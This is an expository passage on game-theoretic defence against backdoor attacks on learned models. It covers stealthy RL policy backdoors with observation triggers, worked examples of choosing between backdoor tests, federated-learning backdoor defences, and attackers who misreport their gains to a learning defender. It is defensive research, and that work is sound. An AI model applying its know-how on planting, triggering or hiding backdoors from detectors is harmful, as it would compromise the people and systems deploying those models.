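In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers*, Wei, Han and colleagues (2025) tried both zero-sum and general-sum payoffs for the same kind of attack. The attacker publishes a *policy* (a rule that chooses an action in each situation) that works well under normal conditions, and a victim adopts it. The attacker can later make small changes to the environment that cause the policy to perform badly.

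In the experiment, a simulated robot moves around a grid of 36 squares. It earns 20 points for reaching a red flag and 2 for a yellow one, and loses 10 if it falls into a trap. It normally slips sideways on 20% of its moves. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker changes this rate to 0% or 60% from moment to moment, depending on where the robot seems to be.

Both players in the researchers' game work for the attacker, with one designing the policy and the other designing the trigger. The victim is represented only by a condition that the policy must score at least 80% of the best possible value when it isn't triggered. This condition serves the same purpose as Kallas and colleagues' accuracy threshold. "Zero-sum" here describes how the attacker's rewards relate to the victim's, rather than a contest between an attacker and a defender.

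With zero-sum rewards, the robot's average score (with later rewards counting slightly less) was 13.49 without the trigger and 1.27 with it. When Wei and colleagues required the policy to perform as well as possible without the trigger, the score with the trigger was 7.67. The stricter acceptance test prevented much of the damage, even though the victim knew nothing about the trigger.

For the general-sum case, Wei and colleagues imagined an attacker who gains 20 when the robot reaches a yellow flag and 10 when it falls into a trap, and loses 2 when it reaches a red flag. When triggered, the robot's score fell to −1.40, while the attacker scored 4.73. They suggest that the attacker lured the robot towards the yellow flags, which brought it close to the traps. They conclude that the zero-sum case is not necessarily the most challenging.

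That conclusion is hard to accept, because an attacker who only wants to lower the victim's score could have used the same policy and trigger as the attacker who prefers yellow flags. That would also have reduced the score to −1.40. If both runs had the same restrictions, as the paper indicates, 1.27 is not the lowest score the zero-sum attacker could have achieved. The likely explanation is that the algorithm is only guaranteed to find a local optimum, an attack that small changes cannot improve. A defender who took 1.27 as the worst case would have underestimated the damage from an attacker with a different goal.

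## What happens when the defender approximates the attacker's objective?

In the warehouse game, the guard cut the average loss from 3/4 to about 1/4 by knowing what the burglar wanted. A defender against a Trojaning attack usually has only an estimate of the attacker's objective. Even if the defender uses that estimate only for the attacker's payoffs and models their own losses correctly, a small error in the estimate can lead to large losses.

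### A choice between two tests

In this invented example, a company deploys models from outside suppliers and has time to run only one of two tests on each model. One test always finds backdoor 1, the other always finds backdoor 2, and neither finds anything else. The attacker can plant only one of the two backdoors. If the company misses backdoor 1, it loses 10 and the attacker gains 2. If it misses backdoor 2, it loses 4 and the attacker gains 6. If it catches the backdoor, it loses nothing (as if a clean replacement were free) and the attacker gains nothing. Each cell shows the company's loss first and the attacker's gain second.

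| | Attacker plants backdoor 1 | Attacker plants backdoor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests for backdoor 1** | 0, 0 | 4, 6 |
| **Company tests for backdoor 2** | 10, 2 | 0, 0 |

Let the company test for backdoor 1 with probability $p$. Its average loss is $10(1-p)$ if the attacker plants backdoor 1 and $4p$ if the attacker plants backdoor 2. The worst-case strategy makes these equal:

$$10(1-p) = 4p, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{5}{7}.$$

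The company then loses at most 20/7 on average, or about 2.86, whatever the attacker wants.

Now suppose the company knows the attacker's gains and publicly commits to its odds, as a model-sharing site might do by describing how it screens uploads. The attacker compares an average gain of $2(1-p)$ from backdoor 1 with $6p$ from backdoor 2. These are equal at $p = 1/4$. If $p$ is slightly higher, the attacker plants backdoor 2, and the company loses $4p$, or about 1. At these odds, the company usually runs the test that catches backdoor 2, and runs the other test just often enough to make backdoor 1 less attractive than backdoor 2.

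This saving depends on the commitment. If the two sides choose simultaneously and the attacker always plants backdoor 2, the company should always test for it, and then the attacker would do better with backdoor 1. In equilibrium, $p$ is exactly 1/4 and the attacker plants backdoor 1 with probability 2/7. The company's two tests are then equally good, because

$$10 \times \tfrac{2}{7} = 4 \times \tfrac{5}{7} = \tfrac{20}{7}.$$

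The company loses the same amount as with the worst-case strategy, so knowing the objective gains it nothing here. The equilibrium odds are also riskier. At $p = 1/4$, each backdoor brings the attacker 1.5 on average, so the attacker could always plant backdoor 1 without reducing its own payoff, and the company would lose 7.5. In this simultaneous game, the company would do well to use the worst-case strategy and ignore what it knows about the attacker.

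### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose the company commits to $p = 0.26$, believing that the attacker gains 2 from backdoor 1. It expects the attacker to plant backdoor 2, and expects to lose 1.04. But the attacker gains 3 from backdoor 1, which makes it worth $3 \times 0.74 = 2.22$ on average, compared with $6 \times 0.26 = 1.56$ for backdoor 2. The attacker therefore plants backdoor 1, and the company loses 7.4 on average.

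If the company had known the true figure, it would have committed to $p$ just above 1/3. The attacker would have planted backdoor 2 and gained about 2, and the company would have lost about 1.33. The mistake therefore increases the attacker's gain by only 0.22, but it increases the company's loss by about 6.07.

An attacker who gains $g$ from backdoor 1 prefers it to backdoor 2 when $g(1-p) > 6p$, or

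$$g > \frac{6p}{1-p}.$$

The table gives this limit for several values of $p$.

| $p$ | Loss if the attacker plants backdoor 2 | Gain from backdoor 1 above which the attacker switches | Loss after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.251 | 1.00 | 2.01 | 7.49 |
| 0.26 | 1.04 | 2.11 | 7.40 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 3 | 6.67 |
| 1/2 | 2.00 | 6 | 5.00 |
| 5/7 | 2.86 | 15 | 2.86 |

Choosing 0.251 instead of 0.26 saves the company less than 0.04 when its estimate is right. At 0.251, an error of 0.1 in that estimate is more than enough to make the attacker switch.

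Overestimating the gain from backdoor 1 does much less harm than underestimating it. If the company believes the gain is 3 when it is 2, it commits to $p$ just above 1/3 and loses 1.33 instead of about 1.

The same plan works if the company knows only that the gain lies between 2 and 3. Every attacker in that range plants backdoor 2, so the loss stays at about 1.33. Even with an upper limit of 10, the company would choose $p$ just above 5/8 and lose about 2.5, which is still less than the 20/7 it would lose with the worst-case strategy. The worst-case strategy is just as good only when the limit reaches 15. But if the company prepares for a gain of at most 3 and the attacker's gain is 3.1, the company loses about 6.67. A rough but reliable upper limit is therefore more useful to the company than a precise figure that may be slightly too low.

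### Why the best commitment is so fragile

As long as the attacker's response stays the same, the company's average loss is linear in $p$, so it is lowest at one end of that range of $p$. The best commitment is therefore either a fixed choice ($p = 0$ or $p = 1$) or a value of $p$ at which the attacker switches backdoors. The attacker is indifferent between the two backdoors there, but the company usually isn't. At $p = 1/4$, the company loses 1 if the attacker picks one backdoor and 7.5 if the attacker picks the other.

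Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that this is the normal case. They call a commitment unstable if the responding player has another, equally good response that is worse for the committing player. If the payoffs are random numbers from a continuous distribution, with probability 1 there is a single best commitment, and it is either a fixed choice or mixed and unstable. The committing player's loss from the other response is also rarely small. If that player's payoffs are spread evenly between $-W$ and $W$, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and the loss is at most $\Delta$ is at most a constant times $\Delta/W$ when $W$ is large.

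Real payoffs are not random numbers, so we can't infer from this result how often the problem arises in practice. Zero-sum games are among the exceptions with probability 0. In a zero-sum game, any two responses that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender, so no commitment is unstable. At $p = 5/7$, for instance, if the attacker gained exactly what the company lost, both would be indifferent between the backdoors.

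The company can avoid relying on a tie by moving slightly away from 1/4. Bulinski and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, in almost all games, a player can get as close as they like to the best possible result this way, even if the other player breaks ties against them. But the closer the company is to 1/4, the smaller the error in its estimate needed to make the attacker switch.

### What a limit on the error guarantees

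Suppose the defender knows the largest possible error in the approximated objective. Let $u(x,y)$ be the attacker's true average gain when the defender uses strategy $x$ and the attacker uses strategy $y$, and let $\hat{u}(x,y)$ be the average gain under the approximated objective. If the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every combination of moves, they also differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for mixed strategies, because the average error cannot exceed the largest error.

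Let $(x^*, y^*)$ be an equilibrium of the approximated game. For any other attacker strategy $y'$,

$$u(x^*,y') \;\le\; \hat{u}(x^*,y') + \varepsilon \;\le\; \hat{u}(x^*,y^*) + \varepsilon \;\le\; u(x^*,y^*) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The middle inequality holds because $y^*$ is the attacker's best response in the approximated game. The other two replace a true gain with an approximated one, or the reverse, and each adds at most $\varepsilon$. So in the real game, the attacker can gain at most $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from $y^*$.

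Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) prove this in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* for games with any number of players, where researchers estimate everyone's payoffs from samples of play. In their setting, each player may gain up to $2\varepsilon$ by deviating. Here the defender knows their own losses exactly, so only the attacker may gain.

This limits only the attacker's extra gain, not the company's loss. Suppose the company solves the simultaneous game using an estimate of 2 for the attacker's gain from backdoor 1, when the true gain is 2.1. It tests for backdoor 1 a quarter of the time and expects to lose 20/7, or about 2.86. An attacker who follows the predicted odds gains about 1.52, while one who always plants backdoor 1 gains 1.575. The difference is about 0.05, well within the limit of $2\varepsilon = 0.2$. But if the attacker always plants backdoor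 1, the company's loss rises from 2.86 to 7.5.

The equilibrium of the true game is hardly different. The company would test for backdoor 1 about 25.9% of the time instead of 25%, and would still lose 20/7. The damage comes from testing at the old odds against an attacker who responds to them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, gives a related warning that payoffs at an approximate equilibrium can be very different from those at an exact one.

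In a zero-sum game, the same proof would limit the extra harm to the defender. The attacker's gain is always the defender's loss, so an attacker who can gain at most $2\varepsilon$ more can do at most $2\varepsilon$ more harm. Ou's remark that the value of the analysis depends heavily on the approximation therefore matters most when the real game is general-sum, where a small error can cause the defender a large loss.

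### Leaving a safety margin

The defender can use the limit of $2\varepsilon$ to choose a safer commitment. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the player who responds may choose any action whose expected payoff is less than $\delta$ below the best one. The player who commits prepares for the most harmful of these actions. This approach works whether the attacker has made a mistake or the defender has misjudged what the attacker wants. If every payoff in the approximated objective is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, setting $\delta$ slightly above $2\varepsilon$ covers every objective the attacker could have.

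In the two-test example, the company needs backdoor 2 to look better than backdoor 1 by at least $\delta$:

$$6p - 2(1-p) \ge \delta, \quad \text{so} \quad p \ge \frac{2+\delta}{8}.$$

The company's loss is then $4p = 1 + \delta/2$. If its estimate of each attacker payoff may be off by up to 0.1, it needs $\delta$ to be slightly more than 0.2, so it tests for backdoor 1 slightly more than 27.5% of the time and loses about 1.10. This safety margin raises its loss by about 0.1, whereas the commitment it replaces could have led to a loss of 7.5.

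Gan and colleagues also give a general limit on the extra loss from such a margin. It depends on what they call the inducibility gap, $\Delta$, which measures how strongly the committing player can push the other towards any chosen action. If the company always tests for backdoor 2, backdoor 1 is better for the attacker by 2. If it always tests for backdoor 1, backdoor 2 is better by 6. $\Delta$ is the smaller of these, 2. When both players' payoffs run from 0 to 1 and $\delta$ is smaller than $\Delta$, the extra loss is at most $\delta/\Delta$. With $\delta = 0.2$, that is 0.1, and because the company's losses run from 0 to 10, the limit scales up to 1. The actual extra loss is 0.1, a tenth of the limit.

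As the margin grows, the result gets worse until it is no better than that of the worst-case strategy. In the example, this happens when each payoff may be wrong by about 1.86, which is large compared with true gains of 2 and 6. Even a poor estimate can therefore be worth using if the company knows how far off it may be.

With only two backdoors, the company can find the right margin by hand. Gan and colleagues prove that finding even a near-optimal strategy is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm is likely to do it quickly for every large game. The running time of their exact method can grow exponentially with the number of actions available to the responding player. This is a serious obstacle when the actions are possible backdoors, since even a ten-class model allows almost ten billion relabellings.

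### Which differences in payoff don't matter

An approximated objective can also be wrong without changing the defender's best choice. Suppose the attacker gains 5 from a missed backdoor 1 and 2 from a missed backdoor 2, half of what the company loses in each case. The game isn't zero-sum, but the attacker ranks every plan as a zero-sum attacker would, so $p = 5/7$ is still the company's best choice. Adding 1 to the attacker's gain in every outcome wouldn't change this either.

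Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, prove that these are the only changes that keep the players' interests completely opposed. A game is *strictly competitive* if, whenever the players switch from one pair of mixed strategies to another, either neither player's expected payoff changes or one rises and the other falls. They show that in any such game, the attacker's gain must have the form

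$$O_A = \lambda L_D + \mu, \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

where $L_D$ is the defender's loss and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the same for every outcome. The game theorist Robert Aumann had stated that strictly competitive games are zero-sum games with rescaled payoffs, but Adler and colleagues could find no proof in the literature, and some writers treated them as a broader class.

One of the two proofs works by contradiction:

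1. Rescale $L_D$ and $O_A$ so that each runs from 0 to 1. The two must reach 1 in the same outcomes and 0 in the same outcomes, or else some change would help both players.
2. Suppose that the rescaled numbers still differ somewhere, and take the outcome where they differ most.
3. Mix strategies between an outcome worth 1 and an outcome worth 0 until the average of $L_D$ equals its value in that outcome. Strict competition means that the average of $O_A$ must also equal its value there.
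4. The average difference between the two is then as large as the largest difference. This is impossible, because the average includes an outcome where the difference is 0.

A later paper, *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024), proves a more general version.

The condition has to cover mixed strategies. Suppose the attacker gains 100 from a missed backdoor 1 and 4 from a missed backdoor 2. The attacker then ranks the individual outcomes in the opposite order to the company. But both prefer a 10% chance of missing backdoor 1 to a certain miss of backdoor 2, because the company loses 1 on average instead of 4 and the attacker gains 10 instead of 4. If the company knows these payoffs, it can commit to $p$ just below 25/26. The attacker still plants backdoor 1, and the company loses only about 0.38 on average. A defender who knows only how the attacker ranks the individual outcomes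 therefore can't conclude that the game is zero-sum.

Payoffs can differ in further ways if the game only has to have the same equilibria as some zero-sum game. Let $a$ be the attacker's choice and $d$ the defender's, and suppose that

$$O_A(a,d) = \lambda L_D(a,d) + r(a) + c(d), \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

Like the discarded data in the filter game, the term $c(d)$ doesn't affect the attacker's best response, and $r(a)$ doesn't affect the defender's, because the defender can't change $a$. The simultaneous game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game in which the attacker's gain and the defender's loss both equal $\lambda L_D + r(a)$.

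If $r(a)$ is zero for every attack, the defender doesn't need to know $\lambda$ or $c(d)$. The attacker's best response to any plan is the attack that harms the defender most, so the worst-case strategy is best whether the two sides move simultaneously or the defender commits first.

If $r(a)$ varies between attacks, the defender does need to know it. Suppose the attacker gains exactly what the company loses, but also gains 3 for planting backdoor 2, whether or not the company catches it. The attacker is now indifferent when $10(1-p) = 4p + 3$, which gives $p = 1/2$ instead of 5/7. The company could limit its loss to about 2 by committing to a $p$ slightly above 1/2, but only if it knew about the extra gain.

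The original two-test game also fits the formula, with $\lambda = 4/7$. Here $r$ is 0 for backdoor 1 and 26/7 for backdoor 2, and $c$ is 0 when the company tests for backdoor 1 and −26/7 when it tests for backdoor 2. So this game has the same equilibrium as a zero-sum game, but a small error in the company's estimate of the attacker's payoffs can still lower the company's payoff by more than 6. Having the same equilibria as a zero-sum game makes a game easier to solve, but it doesn't protect the defender from a wrong estimate.

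### Detecting an attacker who ignores false alarms

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) uses this kind of equivalence to solve a general-sum detection game, in which a defender has to distinguish attackers from ordinary users by their behaviour. An attacker who chooses behaviour $v$ receives a reward $R(v)$, minus a fixed penalty $K$ if the defender detects the attack. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus a penalty for false alarms about ordinary users.

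The attacker doesn't care about false alarms, so the game isn't zero-sum. But the defender's loss from false alarms depends only on which classifier the defender uses, so it belongs in $c(d)$, and $r(a)$ is zero. Dritsoula and colleagues find that the defender's equilibrium strategy is also a worst-case strategy, which guarantees the defender at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the attacker does. They criticise earlier researchers for assuming a worst-case attacker, but the defender in their model can safely assume one too, provided its losses include false alarms.

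They also find that the defender needs only a simple kind of classifier, which flags any behaviour worth at least some threshold to the attacker. With $n$ possible behaviours there are $2^n$ classifiers but at most $n+1$ different thresholds. The defender should usually choose the threshold at random. Let $r_1 < r_2 < \dots$ be the possible rewards. In the middle of the range, the probability of using $r_i$ as the threshold is

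$$\beta_i = \frac{r_i - r_{i-1}}{K}.$$

An attacker who moves from reward $r_{i-1}$ to $r_i$ gains the difference but raises the probability of detection by $\beta_i$. With a detection penalty of $K$, the expected penalty rises by $K\beta_i$, which cancels the gain. In one example, rewards rise in steps of 1 and the penalty is 120, so each threshold in the middle of the range has probability 1/120. The attacker uses only the more rewarding behaviours, and chooses most of them in proportion to how often ordinary users choose them.

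To set these thresholds, the defender has to know $R(v)$, which is easy in the basic model because the attacker's reward is also the defender's loss. Dritsoula and colleagues remark that the defender's loss could be a different function, $D(v)$, without any strategic effect, which is true of the best responses in the simultaneous game. But the difference between $R(v)$ and $D(v)$ depends on the attacker's choice, so it belongs in $r(a)$. The defender then can't work out the thresholds from their own losses, and the equilibrium strategy may no longer minimise their largest possible loss.

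They assume that both players know all the payoffs, so they don't measure the effect of a wrong estimate of $R(v)$. They do test what happens when one side is wrong about what the other knows. In a simulated network, the defender first detects attackers only by how often they access a valuable server. The defender then secretly starts to monitor failed connections as well, and does much better. Once the attacker finds out and adapts, the defender's payoff falls. When both sides know about the second measurement, the defender still does better than with one, but by much less than when the second was secret.

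In the model, attackers keep their reward after detection, as a publisher of fake news keeps the advertising money. Dritsoula and colleagues say that it doesn't fit spam that a filter blocks before anybody reads it. For the same reason, it suits a backdoor that an investigator discovers after a year of staged collisions better than one that the buyer finds before deployment. Dritsoula and colleagues also note that the model, which allows only one kind of attacker, would change significantly with two or more.

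*Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) studies a similar game in which the attacker's costs do affect the defender's strategy. The attacker chooses a probability distribution that generates a series of observations, and the defender decides whether they came from an attacker or an ordinary user. Some distributions cost the attacker more than others. The attacker's cost depends only on the attacker's choice, and the cost of false alarms depends only on the defender's, so the game fits the formula and has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. The defender has to know the attacker's costs to write down that zero-sum game, but Yasodharan and Loiseau's statement that they cannot use any of the convenient properties of zero-sum games still seems too strong.

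They find that, under certain conditions, the defender's error rate falls with more observations as fast as it would if the attacker always used the cheapest distribution. With many observations, the attacker will probably be caught whichever distribution they use, so saving money matters more to them than hiding. A defender who assumed the worst case would prepare for the distribution that is hardest to detect, which may not be the cheapest. But to prepare for the cheapest distribution, the defender has to know which one it is.

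## How can a defender choose without knowing the objective?

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants can prepare for the worst case, assign probabilities to several types of attacker, or try to infer the objective from evidence.

| Policy | What the defender must know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for the worst case | Which attacks are possible and what each would cost the defender | A limit on the average loss, whatever the attacker wants |
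| Assign probabilities | Also the objective and probability of each type of attacker | The lowest average loss, if the list and the probabilities are right |
| Infer the objective | Also evidence about this attacker, and how wrong it could be | Close to the loss of a defender who knows the objective, if the evidence is genuine |

### Preparing for the worst case

In the two-test example, the worst-case strategy limits the company's average loss to about 2.86, compared with about 1 if the company knew the attacker's gains.

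The worst-case policy can lose the user much more when the safe choice is to give up something useful. In the earlier example, a working model is worth 1 to the user and a Trojan does harm of up to 5. A user who considers only the worst case rejects every model from every supplier, even though accepting them would be better on average unless more than a fifth contained a Trojan that always succeeds.

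Some defences sacrifice accuracy instead. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, measured this in federated learning, with 100 participants training a network to sort small photographs into ten classes. One defence, ClipMed, limits the size of each participant's changes and takes the median change for each weight. After the researchers tuned the size limit for the best balance between accuracy and protection, ClipMed still lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 52.8% with no attacker present. When five participants planted a backdoor, it lowered the share of triggered pictures classified as the target from 100% to 53.4%.

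Whether this is worth the cost depends on how likely an attack is, which a worst-case calculation leaves out. Let $\pi$ be the probability of an attack, $u$ the number of triggered inputs for each ordinary one, and $h$ the harm from a successful trigger, measured in ordinary mistakes. ClipMed prevents about 0.47 successes per triggered input and adds 0.18 mistakes per ordinary input, so it is worth using only if

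$$0.47\,\pi u h > 0.18.$$

With a 1% chance of attack and one triggered input per thousand ordinary ones, each triggered input that succeeded would have to do as much harm as about 38,000 ordinary mistakes. Harm on that scale is conceivable for a model that controls access to a bank vault, but not for one that sorts holiday photos.

### Assigning probabilities to attacker types

Suppose the company in the two-test example may face either of two types of attacker. The first gains 2 from backdoor 1 and 6 from backdoor 2, as before. The second gains 6 from backdoor 1 and 2 from backdoor 2. The company still loses 10 if it misses backdoor 1 and 4 if it misses backdoor 2.

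If the company tests for backdoor 1 with probability just above 1/4, the first type plants backdoor 2 and the company loses about 1. The second type plants backdoor 1, and the company loses about 7.5. If the first type has probability $q$, the expected loss is

$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 7.5 = 7.5 - 6.5q.$$

With $q = 0.8$ this is 2.3, the lowest expected loss the company can achieve. But if the true probability is 0.2, the same choice has an expected loss of 6.2.

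| Probability of testing for backdoor 1 | Loss to first type | Loss to second type | Expected loss, $q = 0.8$ | Expected loss, $q = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1/4 | 1.0 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 5/7 (worst-case strategy) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Just below 3/4 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

Testing at just above 1/4 beats the worst-case strategy only if $q$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71, so a company that believes $q$ is 0.8 loses the whole advantage if its estimate is too high by 0.09. It doesn't need a precise figure, though, because if it knows only that $q$ is at least 0.75, it can expect to lose at most about 2.6. The 0.6 plan is a compromise for a company that has some confidence in its probabilities but cannot accept an average loss above 4.

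*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) applies this policy to detecting fraud and spam. It extends the game that Loiseau had studied with Dritsoula and Musacchio by allowing several types of attacker. An attacker of type $i$ who chooses behaviour $v$ gains $u_i(v)$ if undetected and loses $d_i(v)$ if detected. The defender knows these functions and the probability $q_i$ of each type, but not the type of any particular attacker.

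Roussillon and Loiseau show that the defender needs to choose only one number $G_i$ per type, the most that this type may gain on average. If the defender flags $v$ with probability $\pi(v)$, type $i$ gains $u_i(v) - \pi(v)\,[u_i(v)+d_i(v)]$ on average. The lowest flagging probability that keeps every type within its limit is therefore

$$\pi(v) = \max\left\{0,\; \max_i \frac{u_i(v)-G_i}{u_i(v)+d_i(v)}\right\}.$$

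To put this into practice, the defender draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 and flags every behaviour whose $\pi(v)$ is at least that high. The best limits minimise

$$a\sum_i q_i G_i + (1-a)\sum_v C(v)\,P_0(v)\,\pi(v),$$

where $a$ is the share of cases that are attacks, $P_0(v)$ is how often ordinary users choose $v$, and $C(v)$ is the cost of a false alarm. Lower limits reduce the harm from attacks but cause more false alarms.

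Roussillon and Loiseau illustrated this with 284,807 card payments that European customers made in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They considered a single type of fraudster, who gains the amount $A$ of an undetected payment and nothing from a detected one. Blocking a valid payment costs the bank a fraction $\ell$ of its amount. Under the formula, the bank flags a payment above $G$ with probability $1 - G/A$.

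Raising $G$ by one euro lets each fraudster take one euro more, but saves the bank $\ell$ euros on every valid payment above $G$. These effects balance when the share of valid payments above $G$ is

$$\frac{a}{(1-a)\,\ell}.$$

For $\ell = 0.006$ the share is about 29%, and for $\ell = 0.074$ it is about 2.3%. In the experiment, the bank flagged a €700 payment with probability of about 0.9 in the first case, so $G$ was roughly €70, and about 0.1 in the second, so $G$ was roughly €630. If false alarms cost less than about 0.17% of the payment, the bank would do best to block everything. The researchers replaced the recorded frauds with a simulated fraudster who responds optimally, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the method catches real fraud.

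In a simulated game with two types of attacker, one preferred high-numbered behaviours and the other low-numbered ones. Each type did better when the defender thought it less likely, because the defender then had less reason to accept false alarms to catch it.

The defender doesn't need to know the probabilities beforehand if attacks happen often and the defender can identify their types afterwards. Roussillon and Loiseau's online method lowers $G_i$ slightly after each attack of type $i$, and raises the limits when they cause false alarms. Its average excess loss over $T$ cases shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Fraud departments may have enough cases to learn this way, but someone who buys a few models a year does not. The Trojans that scanners catch are also a biased sample of those that exist.

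The model is also limited because every type gains exactly what the defender loses, apart from false alarms. The types differ in how much harm they can do, but none wants something the defender doesn't care about. This makes a wrong probability less dangerous, because $G_i$ limits both a type's gain and the harm it does. The two-test example lacks this safeguard, because at odds of 1/4 the second type gains only 4.5 while the company loses 7.5.

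### Training a defence against simulated attackers

In federated learning, the server sees participants' changes to the model in every round of training, which contain clues about what an attacker is trying to do. Pan, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* that a defence based only on prior probabilities doesn't use these clues, because it stays the same throughout training. They propose a defence that starts from prior probabilities and then adapts, as do Li and colleagues, who are largely the same team.

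The attacker's type includes the objective, the method of attack, and details such as the trigger and target label. Before the real training begins, the server runs simulations:

1. It draws several types from a list of possible attackers.
2. For each type, it adjusts its defence slightly in response to the simulated attack.
3. The simulated attacker then improves its attack against the adjusted defence by trial and error.
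4. The server changes its starting defence so that the adjusted versions do better on average.

If $\theta$ stands for the settings of the starting defence, the server maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[J_D\big(\theta + \eta\,\hat{\nabla} J_D(\tau),\; \phi_\xi^*,\; \xi\big)\big].$$

Here $\xi$ is the attacker's type, $\tau$ is a record of what happened during training, $J_D$ is the defender's reward, and $\phi_\xi^*$ is the best attack for that type. The term with $\eta$ is the adjustment, without which this would be the ordinary problem of finding the best commitment against an average attacker.

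The defence controls three numbers that determine how the server combines the participants' changes and cleans the resulting model. For the simulations, Li and colleagues gave the server 100 genuine pictures of handwritten digits or 200 photographs, and used image generators to produce more. During real training, the server adapted its defence for the first 50 rounds with digits and the first 100 with photographs.

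The table gives results for the photographs after 500 rounds. Each cell shows accuracy on ordinary pictures, followed by the share of triggered pictures that the model classified as the target. In the split-trigger attack, 20 participants each trained on one of four parts of the trigger. The mixed attack added participants who tried to reduce the model's overall accuracy.

| | Plain averaging | ClipMed | FLTrust and NeuroClip | Li and colleagues' defence |
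|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.8%, 10.0% | 52.8%, 12.1% | 71.0%, 10.6% | 70.5%, 10.0% |
| Single-trigger backdoor | 71.4%, 100% | 52.0%, 53.4% | 71.0%, 10.6% | 71.1%, 1.4% |
| Split-trigger backdoor | 70.1%, 78.2% | 49.4%, 62.6% | 66.2%, 99.5% | 67.0%, 28.4% |
| Mixed attack, split trigger | 11.2%, 18.2% | 48.4%, 63.4% | 60.3%, 84.2% | 69.3%, 21.4% |

FLTrust compares participants' changes with the server's own data, and NeuroClip limits the values of neurons in the finished model. Their combined result against the single-trigger backdoor matches the result without an attack to four decimal places, so it may be a copying error. The scores of about 10% without an attacker probably come from pictures that already belonged to the target class.

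The new defence kept accuracy close to that of plain averaging and worked much better than the others against the split trigger. However, its training list included every kind of attack in the table, so this tests a defender who knows the possible types of attack but not which one is present.

Li and colleagues also tested attacks that were not on the list, though these aimed only to reduce accuracy. A defence trained against adaptive attackers performed almost as well against a simpler attack as a defence trained on that attack. A defence trained only on fixed attacks adapted slowly to an adaptive attacker on the digits and failed to adapt on the photographs. Their theoretical guarantee is consistent with these results, because it limits the loss from a new attack only if that attack behaves much like those on the list.

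Their convergence proof assumes that the game is strictly competitive, the condition that Adler and colleagues showed to be equivalent to rescaled zero-sum payoffs. Pan and colleagues state that backdoor attacks satisfy it, but this conflicts with the objectives they give. Their defender wants a low loss on ordinary data, $F(w,U)$, and their backdoor attacker wants to minimise

$$\lambda F(w,U) + (1-\lambda)F(w,U'),$$

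where $U'$ is the poisoned data. With $\lambda$ above 0, a change that lowers only the loss on ordinary data is better for both. The proof therefore doesn't cover such attackers, although the experiments may still be a fair test of the defence.

### Inferring the trigger and target

To simulate a backdoor attacker, the server needs a trigger and a target label. When it doesn't know the label, Li and colleagues have it use an approximated objective. With a single malicious participant whose triggered pictures form the set $D'$, this is

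$$\hat{O}_A(w) = -\min_c \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{\hat{x}\in D'} \ell\big(w,(\hat{x},c)\big).$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the model readily gives picture $\hat{x}$ the label $c$. The server therefore assumes that the attacker's target is the label the model most readily gives to triggered pictures. If the trigger is also unknown, the server uses an image generator to make the most effective trigger it can.

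These guesses worked much less well than knowing the real trigger and target. In a test with an adaptive backdoor attacker, a server that knew both removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. A server that knew only the trigger got unstable results, because its defence sometimes aimed at the wrong label. When the server knew only the target, the backdoor still worked on nearly 50% of triggered pictures at the end of training.

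Li and colleagues then had the server infer the missing information during training. It reconstructed blurred versions of the participants' data from their changes to the model and searched the model for a trigger, much as *Neural Cleanse* does. They report that this reduced the backdoor's effect by nearly 70% when the trigger was unknown, and made the results more stable when the target was unknown. At least in this test, evidence about the actual attacker was more useful than preparing for the strongest trigger. The server inferred only the trigger and target, because the experiment did not require it to infer what the attacker would gain from them.

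### When the attacker lies

A defender can learn about an attacker's gains by trying different commitments and observing the responses. If the company in the two-test example changes its odds several times, the point at which the attacker switches backdoors reveals the ratio between the two gains. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that an attacker who knows the defender is doing this can respond as if its gains were different.

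In their example, one guard protects two targets, A and B, and the defender loses 1 if the attacker reaches an unguarded one. The attacker gains 3 from reaching A unguarded and 1 from B. A defender who knows this guards A three-quarters of the time and B otherwise. Both targets are then worth 3/4 to the attacker on average. Guarding A very slightly less often makes the attacker choose A, so the defender loses only about 1/4 on average.

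Suppose instead that the attacker behaves as if both targets were worth 1. The defender learns to guard each target half the time, and the attacker goes to A. The attacker's average gain doubles to 3/2, and the defender's loss doubles to 1/2. The attacker has in effect pretended that the game is zero-sum, so the defender has learned the worst-case strategy, which requires no information about the attacker.

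Gan and colleagues prove that, in games where a defender spreads limited protection over several targets, an attacker can always lie optimally by making the defender learn the worst-case strategy. Whatever objective the attacker pretends to have, the defender can do at least as well as with that strategy, so the target the attacker chooses must have at least as much protection as the strategy would give it. The attacker therefore can't do better than to face that strategy and pick the most valuable target. If the strategy gives every target some protection, an attacker who pretends that the game is zero-sum can do this without arousing suspicion, because all the targets should then look equally attractive.

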